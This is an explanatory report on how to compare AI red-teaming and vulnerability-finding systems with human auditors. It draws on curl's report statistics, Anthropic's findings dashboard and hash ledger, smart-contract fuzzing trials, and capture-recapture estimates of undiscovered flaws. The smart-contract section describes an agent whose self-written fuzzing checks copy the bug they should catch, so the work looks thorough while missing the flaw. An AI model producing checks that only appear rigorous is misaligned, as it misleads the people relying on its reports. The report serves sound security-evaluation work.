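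Some weaknesses in the design favour the agent and others favour the humans. Ten hours is much shorter than a normal penetration test, which favours a tester that can follow eight leads at once. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. This probably helped everyone, but it means we can't tell whether the agent's heavy scanning would have got it caught. Person 1 did a lot of surveying from outside before receiving the official machine. The researchers also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing the agent's behaviour with Person 2's on this same network. If that version placed second, its design drew on what they had learned from a competitor.

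Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS has only one scored run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The study also used models that are now older. Repeating it with the models that broke into AISI's simulated network would probably show the agent adding more, especially if it could use a browser.

### People working with AI

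Many human testers now use AI themselves, so the comparison has a third arm, humans working with AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university contest. Each of the 17 challenges required contestants to find a hidden piece of text by breaking something. The challenges were new, so no model could have seen the answers. The 41 entrants had an AI assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran 12 fully autonomous set-ups, pairing each of four agent programs with each of the three models.

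The best autonomous setup scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. With the weakest model, the same agent program scored 1,100.

Most teams did worse than the best agents, even though they had access to the same models. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context held teams back more than the models' reasoning did. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. People with experience of using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for beginners.

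This is weak evidence about professional auditors. Thirty-four of the 41 participants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the second-place result came from the best of 12 set-ups. Contest entrants also know that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, whereas finding that out is most of an auditor's job. The study does show that people given a strong model can do worse than the model alone. A company that wants to know what AI adds to its auditors' work has to test its own auditors using AI.

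### One smart-contract audit

Smart contracts are blockchain programs that often hold money directly and that nobody can change after release, so their owners commonly pay for an audit first. In *Wake 5*, Gattermayer and Převrátil (2026) describe their tool for testing such contracts and give the results of one real, anonymised audit. The human auditors reported seven critical, three high and four medium flaws. Six of the critical flaws came from a single method, on which the auditors spent 17 person-days.

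The method is guided fuzzing. An auditor writes a program that lists what users can do, such as deposit and withdraw, and includes a simplified model of how the contract should behave. The fuzzer runs these actions in random order with random amounts and repeatedly compares the contract with the model. If a balance is 50 in the model and 51 in the contract, the auditor has a possible bug to investigate. Auditors find many bugs while still writing the program, before any long run.

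The researchers gave the same fuzzing task to an AI agent twice:

| Tester | Critical | High | Medium | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human report, all methods | 7 | 3 | 4 | Not recorded |
| Human guided fuzzing | 6 | 0 | 1 | 17 person-days |
| Agent, run 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 84 hours |
| Agent, run 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 28 hours |

The first run took three times as long as the second but found fewer flaws at every level of severity. It found six flaws in total, the second run found ten, and the human fuzzers found seven. A vendor could therefore make the system appear to outperform the human fuzzers by showing a customer only the second run.

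These totals cannot show what the agent added to the audit. All ten flaws from the second run could be among the 14 in the human report, in which case it added nothing, or several could be new. If its three high-severity flaws are the same three in the report, the agent found by fuzzing what the auditors had needed other methods to find. The auditors' 17 days of labour are also not directly comparable to the agent's 28 hours of running time.

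Gattermayer and Převrátil describe how an agent's fuzzing can look thorough yet miss a serious flaw. Suppose a bank contract mistakenly credits customers with twice what they pay in. An agent that builds its model of the expected behavior by reading the contract may copy the doubling into it. The contract and the model then always agree, so the fuzzer reports no problem. An auditor who reasons from what a bank should do would add a separate check that the total credited never exceeds the money held, which would expose the error. Human auditors can make the agent's mistake too, but the risk is a reason to review the checks an agent wrote as well as the flaws it reported.

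They also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a real blockchain program with known bugs. Most of the questions named a possible problem and asked whether it was real. The models confirmed between 58% and 71% of 55 real bugs and correctly dismissed 80% to 89% of 79 false leads. In a separate trial, a smaller model that was told only to analyse the security of the code found five or six of 45 known bugs. The model's size may explain much of the drop, but the ARTEMIS trials with hints also suggest that hints help. As with CyberGym, a benchmark made from old audit reports will overstate how well an AI system finds bugs if its questions describe them.

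### How to run a fair comparison

The AI system and the human auditors should first receive the same written scope, because a tester cannot find a flaw in something outside the assignment. Finifter missed eight flaws only because they were out of scope. In blockchain finance, Gattermayer and Převrátil cite a dataset of incidents from the first half of 2026, in which 68 of the victims had an identifiable earlier audit. Attack paths outside the scope of every such audit accounted for 94% of the money lost. If the AI system may search the whole product and the auditors only the payment module, the extra findings show the value of a wider scope, which the company could also have bought from the auditors. Both should also keep a record of what they examined.

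The AI agent and the human testers also need the same accounts, source code, documents and right to ask the owner questions. The agent should have a browser if the people have one. If the company's auditors normally use AI tools, they should use them in the test, since a ban would make the baseline unlike the audits the company buys. Everyone should also test the same frozen version. Freezing a live network would leave critical flaws open for weeks, so a private copy is better.

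It is hard to compare people and AI systems over an equal number of hours. Ten hours of ARTEMIS may include several sub-agents working at once, and Codex ran for less than 20 minutes of its ten hours. Set-up time is also easy to leave out. The hourly discovery rates in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* count only the time spent reviewing possible flaws, which favors the automated tools because they must first be installed and configured. The company should record each person's working time, each system's running time, the money spent on both, and the time of every finding. It can then compare the findings at equal cost, or after any number of hours, without running the test again.

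The hardest requirement to meet is having enough testers. The ten people in Lin and colleagues' study found between 3 and 13 valid flaws each (mean 6.9, standard deviation about 3.6). The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS found nine, which was more than eight of the testers found and fewer than the other two. The GPT-5 version found six, which was more than four testers found, fewer than five, and the same as one. A company that hired one of the ten at random could have concluded that either version was better or worse than a human tester.

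Suppose that a company wants to detect a true difference of three flaws (δ) between the average auditor and the average AI run, and that AI runs vary as much as people do. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% standard, the number needed on each side is about

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)² = 15.7 × (3.6/3)² ≈ 23

where σ is the standard deviation. Hardly any company will pay 23 auditors to test the same product.

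A smaller test can still show a buyer whether to pay for an AI run or another auditor. Suppose four auditors work separately on the same copy of the system, and the AI system also runs four times from scratch. The buyer combines three auditors' lists of flaws, then counts how many new flaws the fourth auditor adds and how many each AI run adds to the same three lists. Leaving out each auditor in turn gives four figures for an extra auditor and 16 for an AI run. The figures reuse the same lists, so they aren't independent and the averages are rough. But they show whether the AI adds about one flaw or about eight, and how much that changes from run to run. The overlaps between the auditors' lists also help estimate how many flaws everyone missed.

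Rating the findings blind takes some preparation. In the ARTEMIS study, participants sent their reports directly to the group that had built the agent. Even without names, it would have been easy to guess who wrote each report, because six of the 11 titles from the agent's mixed-model version begin with "Critical" and none of the human testers' titles do. Someone outside the judging should rewrite every report in the same plain format, remove the tester's own severity rating and shuffle the order. That person should withhold the list of who found what until the judges have settled every rating.

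## Checking that findings are real, new and serious

Judges who rate shuffled, anonymous reports still need a rule for which ones count, and so does a team reading a vendor's total, because the rule can change the result more than the choice of tester. For the OSS Scanner's 45 reports to curl, precision (the share of reported findings that are real) was 91% if "real" means that the report described an actual defect, and 11% if it means that the maintainers accepted a vulnerability.

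### Six checks for each candidate

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, so that the people with the least time see the fewest candidates.

1. Reproduce it. An engineer who does not work for the vendor runs the supplied input on a clean copy of the software. A script can do most of this.
2. Confirm that it crosses a security boundary. Somebody who knows the software's documented rules decides whether the behaviour breaks one of them.
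3. Confirm that an attacker can reach it. A security engineer traces a path from something an outsider controls to the flawed code, in the set-up that the owner actually runs.
4. Check whether it is already known or fixed. Somebody searches the project's bug tracker, published advisories, the latest version and the tester's own other reports.
5. Rate its severity blind. A reviewer with no stake in the result rates a rewritten report without seeing the vendor's rating.
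6. Ask the maintainer. Only the people who own the code can say whether they accept the flaw as a vulnerability and will repair it.

The search for known flaws takes little effort, but it is better done after findings have been reproduced. Two reports can describe the same mistake in very different words, and this is hard to see until somebody has reproduced both.

A candidate finding with no evidence should not enter the queue. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by SRLabs, a security firm that audits code, recommends that before anyone starts work on a finding, they ask for at least a small reproducer, a failing test, or an argument tracing a path from untrusted input to a sensitive action.

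Reproducing a finding does not show whether it matters. The five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report on curl had been checked only by a second look at the source code. Stenberg and the curl security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of Low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The same report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, almost all of them correct. The model was much better at finding odd behaviour in the code than at determining whether that behaviour was a vulnerability.

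Good evidence makes the early checks fast. The High-severity curl flaw that Anthropic reported on 15 September came with a complete, runnable demonstration, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours.

The curl project has counted its reports for years, so its records allow a rough comparison. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* covers the first five and a half years of a programme that paid outsiders for valid reports. The source for August 2026 is AISLE, a competitor of Anthropic. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes 29 reports that AISLE sent just after OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools had found nothing.

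| Source of the reports | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15% | 12–19% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 4–62% |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | 21% | 10–38% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 11% | 5–23% |

By this measure, the AI systems were about as precise as the public had been, and the differences between them could easily be luck. Curl also raised its standard for a Low vulnerability during 2026, so it probably accepted a few fewer of the OSS Scanner's reports. The rejected reports were still better than usual. Stenberg estimates that about 43% of reports earlier in the year turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the scanner's. He concludes that the scanner's reports were good but that it classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

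### Anthropic's dashboard as a funnel

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its models' findings in open-source software. The figures for 2 November 2026 show how many had passed each stage.

| Stage | Findings | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspicion, before any checking |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Severe-looking findings had priority |
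| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | Duplicates and bugs that nobody will fix |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | Possible false positives |
| Reported, both routes | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Any reply to the report |
| Patched | 629 | Repairs that Anthropic knows about |

Six outside security firms reproduce each issue, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write the report for the maintainer. They had reviewed 17% of the candidates.

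The table combines two routes, because 63% of the reports did not go through the outside firms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The overall patch rate of 12% (629 patches for 5,087 reports) therefore doesn't show the rate for either route.

Fewer than a third of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through the firms. The rest must be a mixture of duplicates, bugs that maintainers would ignore, and valid findings that nobody had sent yet. Anthropic attributes the delay in sending findings to limited capacity. It doesn't say how many findings fall into each group, and a buyer would learn more from that breakdown than from the headline rate.

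### What the 94.2% means

The firms confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed findings as real, or 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this share the true positive rate and counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as confirmed. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer will probably leave alone, for example because it lies outside the attacks the project tries to resist or because the code is normally unreachable. A finding can therefore count as a true positive even if it fails the checks for a security boundary, reachability or novelty.

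The rate is still strong evidence that the models rarely invent defects, since outsiders reproduced thousands of the reported ones. But it resembles the 91% at curl much more than the 11%, and a buyer who wants to know how many vulnerabilities a report will contain needs a figure like the 11%.

The 94.2% rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, and those are probably easier to confirm because many are memory errors that crash the program on demand. The unreviewed candidates would include almost 29,800 real findings if 94.2% were real, but about 15,800 if half were.

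The firms could settle this by reviewing a random sample of 200 unreviewed candidates, which would give the true share to within about seven percentage points. That would add about 3% to the reviewing they have already done.

Anthropic has instead moved some of the checking to maintainers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) names human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. Under the terms of the service, OSS Scanner, maintainers have to verify the reports and fixes themselves, according to *Anthropic Launches Free AI Security Scans for Open Source* (Abdullahi, 2026). Maintainers get findings sooner, but volunteers now do work that Anthropic had been paying security firms to do.

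### Duplicates, withdrawals and patches

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with the dashboard several times. In September 2026, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 findings marked fixed, 245 marked withdrawn and two marked duplicate. Because more findings had been withdrawn or marked duplicate than fixed, Garrity doubted the 91.4% true positive rate that Anthropic then claimed.

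Withdrawn entries, duplicates and unfixed findings are weaker evidence against the true-positive rate than they seem. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or learns that the issue was already known, but also when somebody edits the details, because the edited version gets a new entry. Duplicates count as true positives by definition, and an unfixed finding may be waiting for a busy maintainer. Nearly all the findings could therefore be real defects even though few have led to a fix.

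By November, VulnCheck counted 217 fixed, 419 withdrawn and about 1,670 duplicates, with the duplicates making up about 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so the jump in duplicates shows mainly that the models kept reporting the same flaws. VulnCheck took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Fuzzers also report the same bug repeatedly, and the 37,966 candidates probably contain many repeats too.

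Some of the duplicates had already reached maintainers. The November update showed lower totals than October's for findings reported, findings acknowledged and findings that Anthropic reported directly. Anthropic explained that many reported findings duplicated others of its own, and that it had stopped counting these and some findings it had withdrawn. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the totals publicly, but anyone who quoted the October figures overstated the result.

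Other people found some of the flaws first. Garrity found 18 published entries whose patch was older than Anthropic's report. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, from June, gives the example of an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such a flaw counts as a true positive, but the report added nothing for the project.

VulnCheck also emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629. The ledger is probably behind, since it has only about half as many fixes as the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck has traced to Anthropic. Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, and Anthropic should explain the gap.

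Anthropic has a reasonable reply to much of the criticism. It calls the number of true positives only "one proxy for impact" and considers patches a more reliable but slow one. Outside triage limits how many reports go out, and maintainers need time to fix the flaws. Some release a fix without publishing an advisory, which makes patches hard for outsiders to count. Waiting to publish details after a patch adds further delay. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the main deadline from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from January 2027, which should make the record easier to check.

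Patches are an imperfect measure too. SRLabs describes a discussion about OpenSC, a smart card library, in which a developer proposed replacing a function partly because it attracted automated reports. Such a patch would count the same as one that removes a serious flaw. Curl's maintainers also fix bugs that they refuse to call vulnerabilities.

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. He had a point about verification, though publishing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic has since released details of more than a hundred findings. It could release much more without endangering anyone, starting with how many of the confirmed findings were duplicates and how many the maintainers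 declined.

### Who rates the severity

Garrity found that, among the findings both the model and a maintainer had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard seems to show much closer agreement. Outside firms gave the same rating as the model for 88.0% of 1,868 findings and were within one level for 97.9%.

The two results probably differ because they include different findings. The 1,868 findings come from the ledger, and Anthropic reports severe findings first, so one that a firm had downgraded to low was less likely to be included. Anthropic's May figures, which were not limited to the ledger, were much worse. The firms had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and only 62% kept such a rating. Even in the November data, the firms agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings.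 Some of the agreement could also come from anchoring, if reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

Maintainers know things that the model and the firms may not, such as that hardly anybody turns on the affected option. They also have a reason to rate flaws as less severe, since every accepted vulnerability means an advisory and more work. Their ratings are the best available evidence of how a flaw affects normal users, but I would not treat them as neutral.

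Severity scores were sometimes inflated before AI red teaming. In late 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored a curl flaw 9.1 out of 10 (Critical), while the curl project rated it Low. After Stenberg objected, CISA cut the score to 3.4 within ninety minutes. Reviewers who must score thousands of flaws in unfamiliar software often assume the worst case.

A blind rating works best when the reviewer also writes down the assumptions behind it: who the attacker is, what access they start with, and which settings must be on. Garrity complains that Anthropic's ledger omits the individual CVSS ratings that would show these assumptions, so nobody can tell which one raised a rating. A company that knows the assumptions can start from the reviewer's rating and change only those that don't fit its own systems.

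### What a hash commitment can prove

A vendor that finds a flaw in March and publishes it in September may want to prove that it knew in March, without revealing the flaw before September. Anthropic's ledger does this with hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same string.

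Anthropic records each finding in a file with a fixed layout that includes the project, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it, its severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration. It then publishes the file's SHA-3-512 hash in a ledger. An attacker can't learn anything useful from this hash, because nobody could guess the whole file. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic had that exact description when it published the hash.

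A hash proves that Anthropic had a finding only from the day outsiders could first see the hash. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. Garrity noted in September that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so the gap between the listed date and publication could be months. Checking whether Anthropic found a flaw before a rival fixed it therefore requires a dated copy of the ledger from an independent archive.

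A hash is also no evidence that the finding is valid, new or severe, or that a model found it without help. A vendor could commit hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the ten that proved correct. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash and by marking withdrawn entries, so a large number of unrevealed or withdrawn entries would be visible. But the ledger contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, not candidates that failed review, so it cannot be used to calculate the false alarm rate.

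Hashes are more useful in a buyer's own trial. When the AI system finishes, the vendor sends the buyer a hash of its full list of findings, and the auditors do the same. Both sides then hand over their lists. Neither can add a flaw after seeing the other's results, because its list would no longer match its hash.

### The cost of false alarms

If checking one report takes t hours and the precision is p, each accepted vulnerability takes t/p hours of checking. At two hours a report, that is about 13 hours at the bug bounty's precision and 18 at the OSS Scanner's. The vendor does not pay for this time unless the buyer charges it to the trial.

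Curl's bounty programme shows what happens when reports take almost no effort to make but maintainers have to check them. It began in April 2019 and paid roughly $500 for a Low vulnerability and almost $5,000 for a High one. Reporters lost nothing by submitting weak findings, and AI tools later made those findings very easy to write up. Curl stopped the programme on 31 January 2026, which *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

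By spring the invented reports had almost disappeared. Ending the payments may have helped, but the models improved at about the same time, so it's hard to say which mattered more. The workload did not fall, because curl received hundreds of reports, all written with some help from AI, and most described real problems. The maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports. In October they stopped handling minor flaws in private, and *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says the key maintainers all felt strained and overloaded. Reports of Low and Medium flaws now go on a public page where anybody can help assess them, which also gives attackers slightly more time to study each flaw before the fix ships.

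Real but trivial findings can therefore exhaust a team as much as false ones. Stenberg spread the 45 OSS Scanner reports over several days to protect the other maintainers, and eleven of the bugs were still open two weeks after the reports arrived. He may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this minor. A company that buys AI red teaming can avoid some of this work by agreeing on a weekly report limit with the vendor and requiring the vendor to merge duplicates before sending reports.

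## Estimating how many flaws remain

Once triage is finished, the team has a list of valid flaws from each tester, but it doesn't know how many flaws everyone missed. Testers who search the same software separately will find some of the same flaws, and the more their lists overlap, the fewer flaws probably remain.

### Counting frogs and flaws

In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed estimating the number of hidden vulnerabilities with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count frogs in a pond. In Geer's example, a biologist catches 41 frogs, bands them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, and six have bands. If the same fraction of all the frogs in the pond have bands, the pond holds about 424 frogs (41 × 62 ÷ 6).

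With software, the first tester's list replaces the bands. Suppose that the first tester finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The second tester found a share m/n₁ of the first tester's flaws. If the second tester is equally good at finding all the other flaws, n₂ is the same share of the unknown total N, so n₂ = N × m/n₁. Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

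N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

In the worked example, the fuzzers found 40 flaws and the auditors found 30, including 12 that the fuzzers also found. The auditors therefore found 30% of the fuzzers' flaws, so the 30 they found should be about 30% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. With the AI system's finds, the team now has 76, so about 24 remain.

When the overlap is small, one shared flaw more or less changes the answer a lot, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction, from 1951, treats both testers as if they had found one extra, imaginary flaw, and takes it off again at the end:

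N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This lowers the frog estimate from 424 to 377, and the estimate for the team's software from 100 to 97.

A company can also apply the method to records it already has. Microsoft Research's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* (2014) multiplies the number of bugs that a company's engineers found by the number that outsiders reported, then divides by the number that both found. In its invented example, the engineers found 40 bugs and the outsiders 20, with four on both lists. The post puts the total at 100, but its formula gives 200. To estimate the share of all bugs that the outsiders found, the post divides the four shared bugs by the outsiders' 20 and gets 20%. It should have divided by the engineers' 40, which gives 10%.

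### Two estimates from the same lists

The team can also treat the fuzzers and auditors as a single tester that found 58 flaws and compare it with the AI system, which found 50. The two lists share 32 flaws, so the estimated total is 58 × 50 / 32, or about 91. That leaves about 15 flaws to find instead of 24.

The two estimates differ because of three flaws. If the software had exactly 100 flaws and the three methods worked independently, the AI system would share about 29 flaws with the other two, and the second calculation would also give 100. It actually shared 32. The three extra matches could easily be luck, or they could occur because the auditors and the AI system both read source code and tend to notice the same mistakes, in which case the second estimate, 91, is too low. We can't tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

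### What has to be true

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is reliable only under four conditions.

- The set of flaws stays the same during both searches. If the company repairs a flaw after the first search, the second tester can't find it, so the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Microsoft Research suggests counting only bugs in code that two versions have in common. The same series warns that the method suits continuously updated online services badly, because the owner repairs most bugs before a second person can find them.
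- The testers search independently. A tester who looks up known bugs and avoids reporting them again reduces the overlap, and one who searches where others have just found something increases it.
- Somebody matches the duplicates correctly. If the person comparing the fuzzers' and auditors' lists misses three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. If that person wrongly merges three pairs of different flaws, it falls to 80.
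- Every flaw is equally easy to find.

The last condition is stricter than it needs to be. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the first and second tester find a particular flaw. With large numbers of flaws, the formula gives roughly

estimate ≈ N × (average p₁ × average p₂) / average of (p₁ × p₂)

If the two chances are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate is about right, even if some flaws are much harder to find than others. The estimate is too high if the flaws that are easy for one tester are hard for the other, and too low if the same flaws are easy for both.

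### Specialists and easy flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws in the code that parses incoming files and 100 in its logic, such as missing permission checks. The first tester, perhaps a fuzzer, finds 60% of the parser flaws and 2% of the logic flaws. The second, perhaps an auditor, finds 10% of the parser flaws and 50% of the logic flaws.

| | Parser flaws | Logic flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
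| Actual number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First tester finds | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Second tester finds | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Both find | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 100 | 100 | 531 |

The combined lists give an estimate of 531 flaws for a program that has 200. The testers find few of the same flaws because they look for different things, and the formula treats the small overlap as a sign of a large number of flaws. Separate estimates for each kind of flaw give the right answer here, but only on average. The testers share one logic flaw on average, and there is a 37% chance that they share none. Geer repeats a recommendation from Vander Wiel and Votta, who studied design reviews, that each group of flaws should be large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of them.

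Testers who find the same easy flaws cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous because it makes the software look safer than it is. Suppose a program has 50 easy flaws, each of which either tester finds 80% of the time, and 150 hard ones, each of which either tester finds 2% of the time. Each tester finds about 43 flaws, about 32 of them the same, so the estimated total is 43 × 43 / 32, or about 58. The testers have found about 54 between them, so a manager would conclude that only about four remain, when there are actually about 146.

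Real data can contain both errors. Finifter and Wagner compared lists of 71 and 39 flaws, with 19 in common, which gives an estimate of 146 flaws in total. But 18 of the 19 shared flaws were on one website. The other eight websites together had only one, which is far too few for any estimate.

### Models that relax the conditions

Biologists have models for animals that are not equally easy to catch. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe four that suit software inspections, in which several people read the same document separately. (Geer's column swaps the definitions of Mh and Mt.)

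| Model | Are all flaws equally easy to find? | Are all testers equally good? | Common estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Yes | Yes | Maximum likelihood |
| Mt | Yes | No | Lincoln-Petersen, Chapman |
| Mh | No | Yes | Jackknife, Chao |
| Mth | No | No | Another by Chao |

The jackknife and Chao's estimate for model Mh are simple enough to work out by hand. Let D be the number of distinct flaws the testers found, k the number of testers, f₁ the number of flaws exactly one tester found, and f₂ the number exactly two found.

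The jackknife starts by asking how many flaws the team would have missed with one tester fewer. Leaving out each tester in turn loses f₁/k flaws on average. If the number of flaws missed shrinks in proportion to 1/k as testers join, the total is

N ≈ D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

This is the first-order version, and higher-order versions also use f₂ and beyond. Chao's estimate compares the flaws that one tester found with those that two found:

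N ≈ D + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If most flaws are on only one list and few are on two, many others are probably on none.

In the worked example, D is 76. Of these flaws, 37 were found by exactly one method (13 + 6 + 18) and 34 by exactly two (7 + 15 + 12). The jackknife gives 76 + 37 × 2/3, or about 101, and Chao's formula gives 76 + 37²/68, or about 96. Both are close to the original 100, which is reassuring, but they use the same lists and would share any error in them.

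Neither formula can account for flaws that almost nobody finds. If four testers instead of two searched the program with 50 easy and 150 hard flaws, they would find about 62, and both formulas would estimate a total of about 71, when the program has 200. The first-order jackknife estimate can never exceed twice the number of flaws found. The ten professionals on the university network found 49 flaws, about 41 of which appeared on only one list. For them, the jackknife gives a total of about 86, which is probably too low.

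None of the four models allows for testers who specialise. In model Mth, a strong tester is better at finding every flaw by the same factor, but a fuzzer may be much better than an auditor at finding memory errors and useless at finding missing permission checks. Briand and colleagues point out this gap and mention an estimator by Ebrahimi that allows for testers who specialise or work together. They did not test it because their inspectors did neither.

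### Thirty years of inspections

Software engineers have been trying these methods since the 1970s. In 1972 Mills suggested planting flaws in a program and using the share that testers find to estimate the total. If testers find 30 of 40 planted flaws and 45 real ones, they have probably found about three quarters of the real ones too, so the program has about 60 real flaws in total. Planted flaws tend to be easier to find, which makes the estimate too low. In 1973 Basin proposed comparing two testers' lists of flaws.

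Starting in 1992, Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied capture-recapture to design reviews, in which inspectors read a document separately before meeting to discuss it. Nobody knew how many faults the documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors said they did, but this is weak support, since people who had all missed the same faults would also find a low estimate plausible.

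Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using NASA experiments in which six to eight professionals read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the inspectors' lists to calculate each formula's estimate for every possible team of two or more, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

With two inspectors, the typical Lincoln-Petersen estimate was 45% too low and the typical jackknife estimate was 52% too low. With three, the jackknife was still 28% too low. With four or more, models that allow some defects to be easier to find than others were usually within 5% to 16% of the actual number. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and the jackknife, because Chao's estimates were sometimes far too high. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998)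 reports one Chao estimate from two inspectors that was about four times the actual number.

Briand and colleagues advise against correcting an estimate for the usual error. If three testers typically give an estimate 28% too low, the correction would raise the worked example's 101 to about 140. When Briand and colleagues tried this on their own data, the average error became smaller but the spread became larger, and for single documents the correction often replaced an underestimate with an overestimate.

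These results probably don't transfer directly to AI red teaming. The inspectors had similar skills and read short documents, so the estimates were wrong mostly because everyone missed the same hard defects. Fuzzers, auditors and AI systems differ much more. Their specialisation could push the estimate up instead of down, and a buyer can't assume that the two errors would cancel out.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic about small teams. They simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, with two inspectors and 30 defects. Chapman's formula was the only one that always gave an estimate, and using it to decide whether to inspect again usually led to a better decision than the industry's normal practice of never reinspecting. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. For example, if a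 company wants its inspectors to find at least 57% of the defects and they have found 20 of 30, an estimate of 24 total defects is 20% too low but still leads to the right decision, which is not to inspect again.

Chapman's formula always gives an estimate, but that estimate can be very wrong. In one situation, all 30 defects were hard to find and both inspectors were weak, so they usually found no defects in common. Lincoln-Petersen gave no estimate in 971 of the 1,000 simulations, while Chapman's formula typically estimated two defects.

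*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most studies recommended the jackknife, but that there was too little experience of using the method in real projects. *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (Padberg, 2002) called the existing estimates "far too unreliable", while *Estimating the number of components with defects* (Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues) found that such methods worked quite well in a case study of release decisions. Microsoft Research treats its own estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about two, and wants at least ten bugs on each list and three or four on both, which is a sensible minimum for a security team too.

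### Searching again after the repairs

A team that repairs flaws after each search can't measure the overlap, but it can measure how much the catch falls. Suppose that every search finds the same share p of the flaws that remain. The first search finds a = pN. The second finds b = p(N − a), which is pN − pa, or a − pa. So p = (a − b)/a, and since N = a/p,

N ≈ a² / (a − b)

Biologists call this a removal estimate. In Geer's example, one hunt takes 78 frogs out of the pond and a second, equally long hunt takes 57, so the estimated original population is 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290 frogs.

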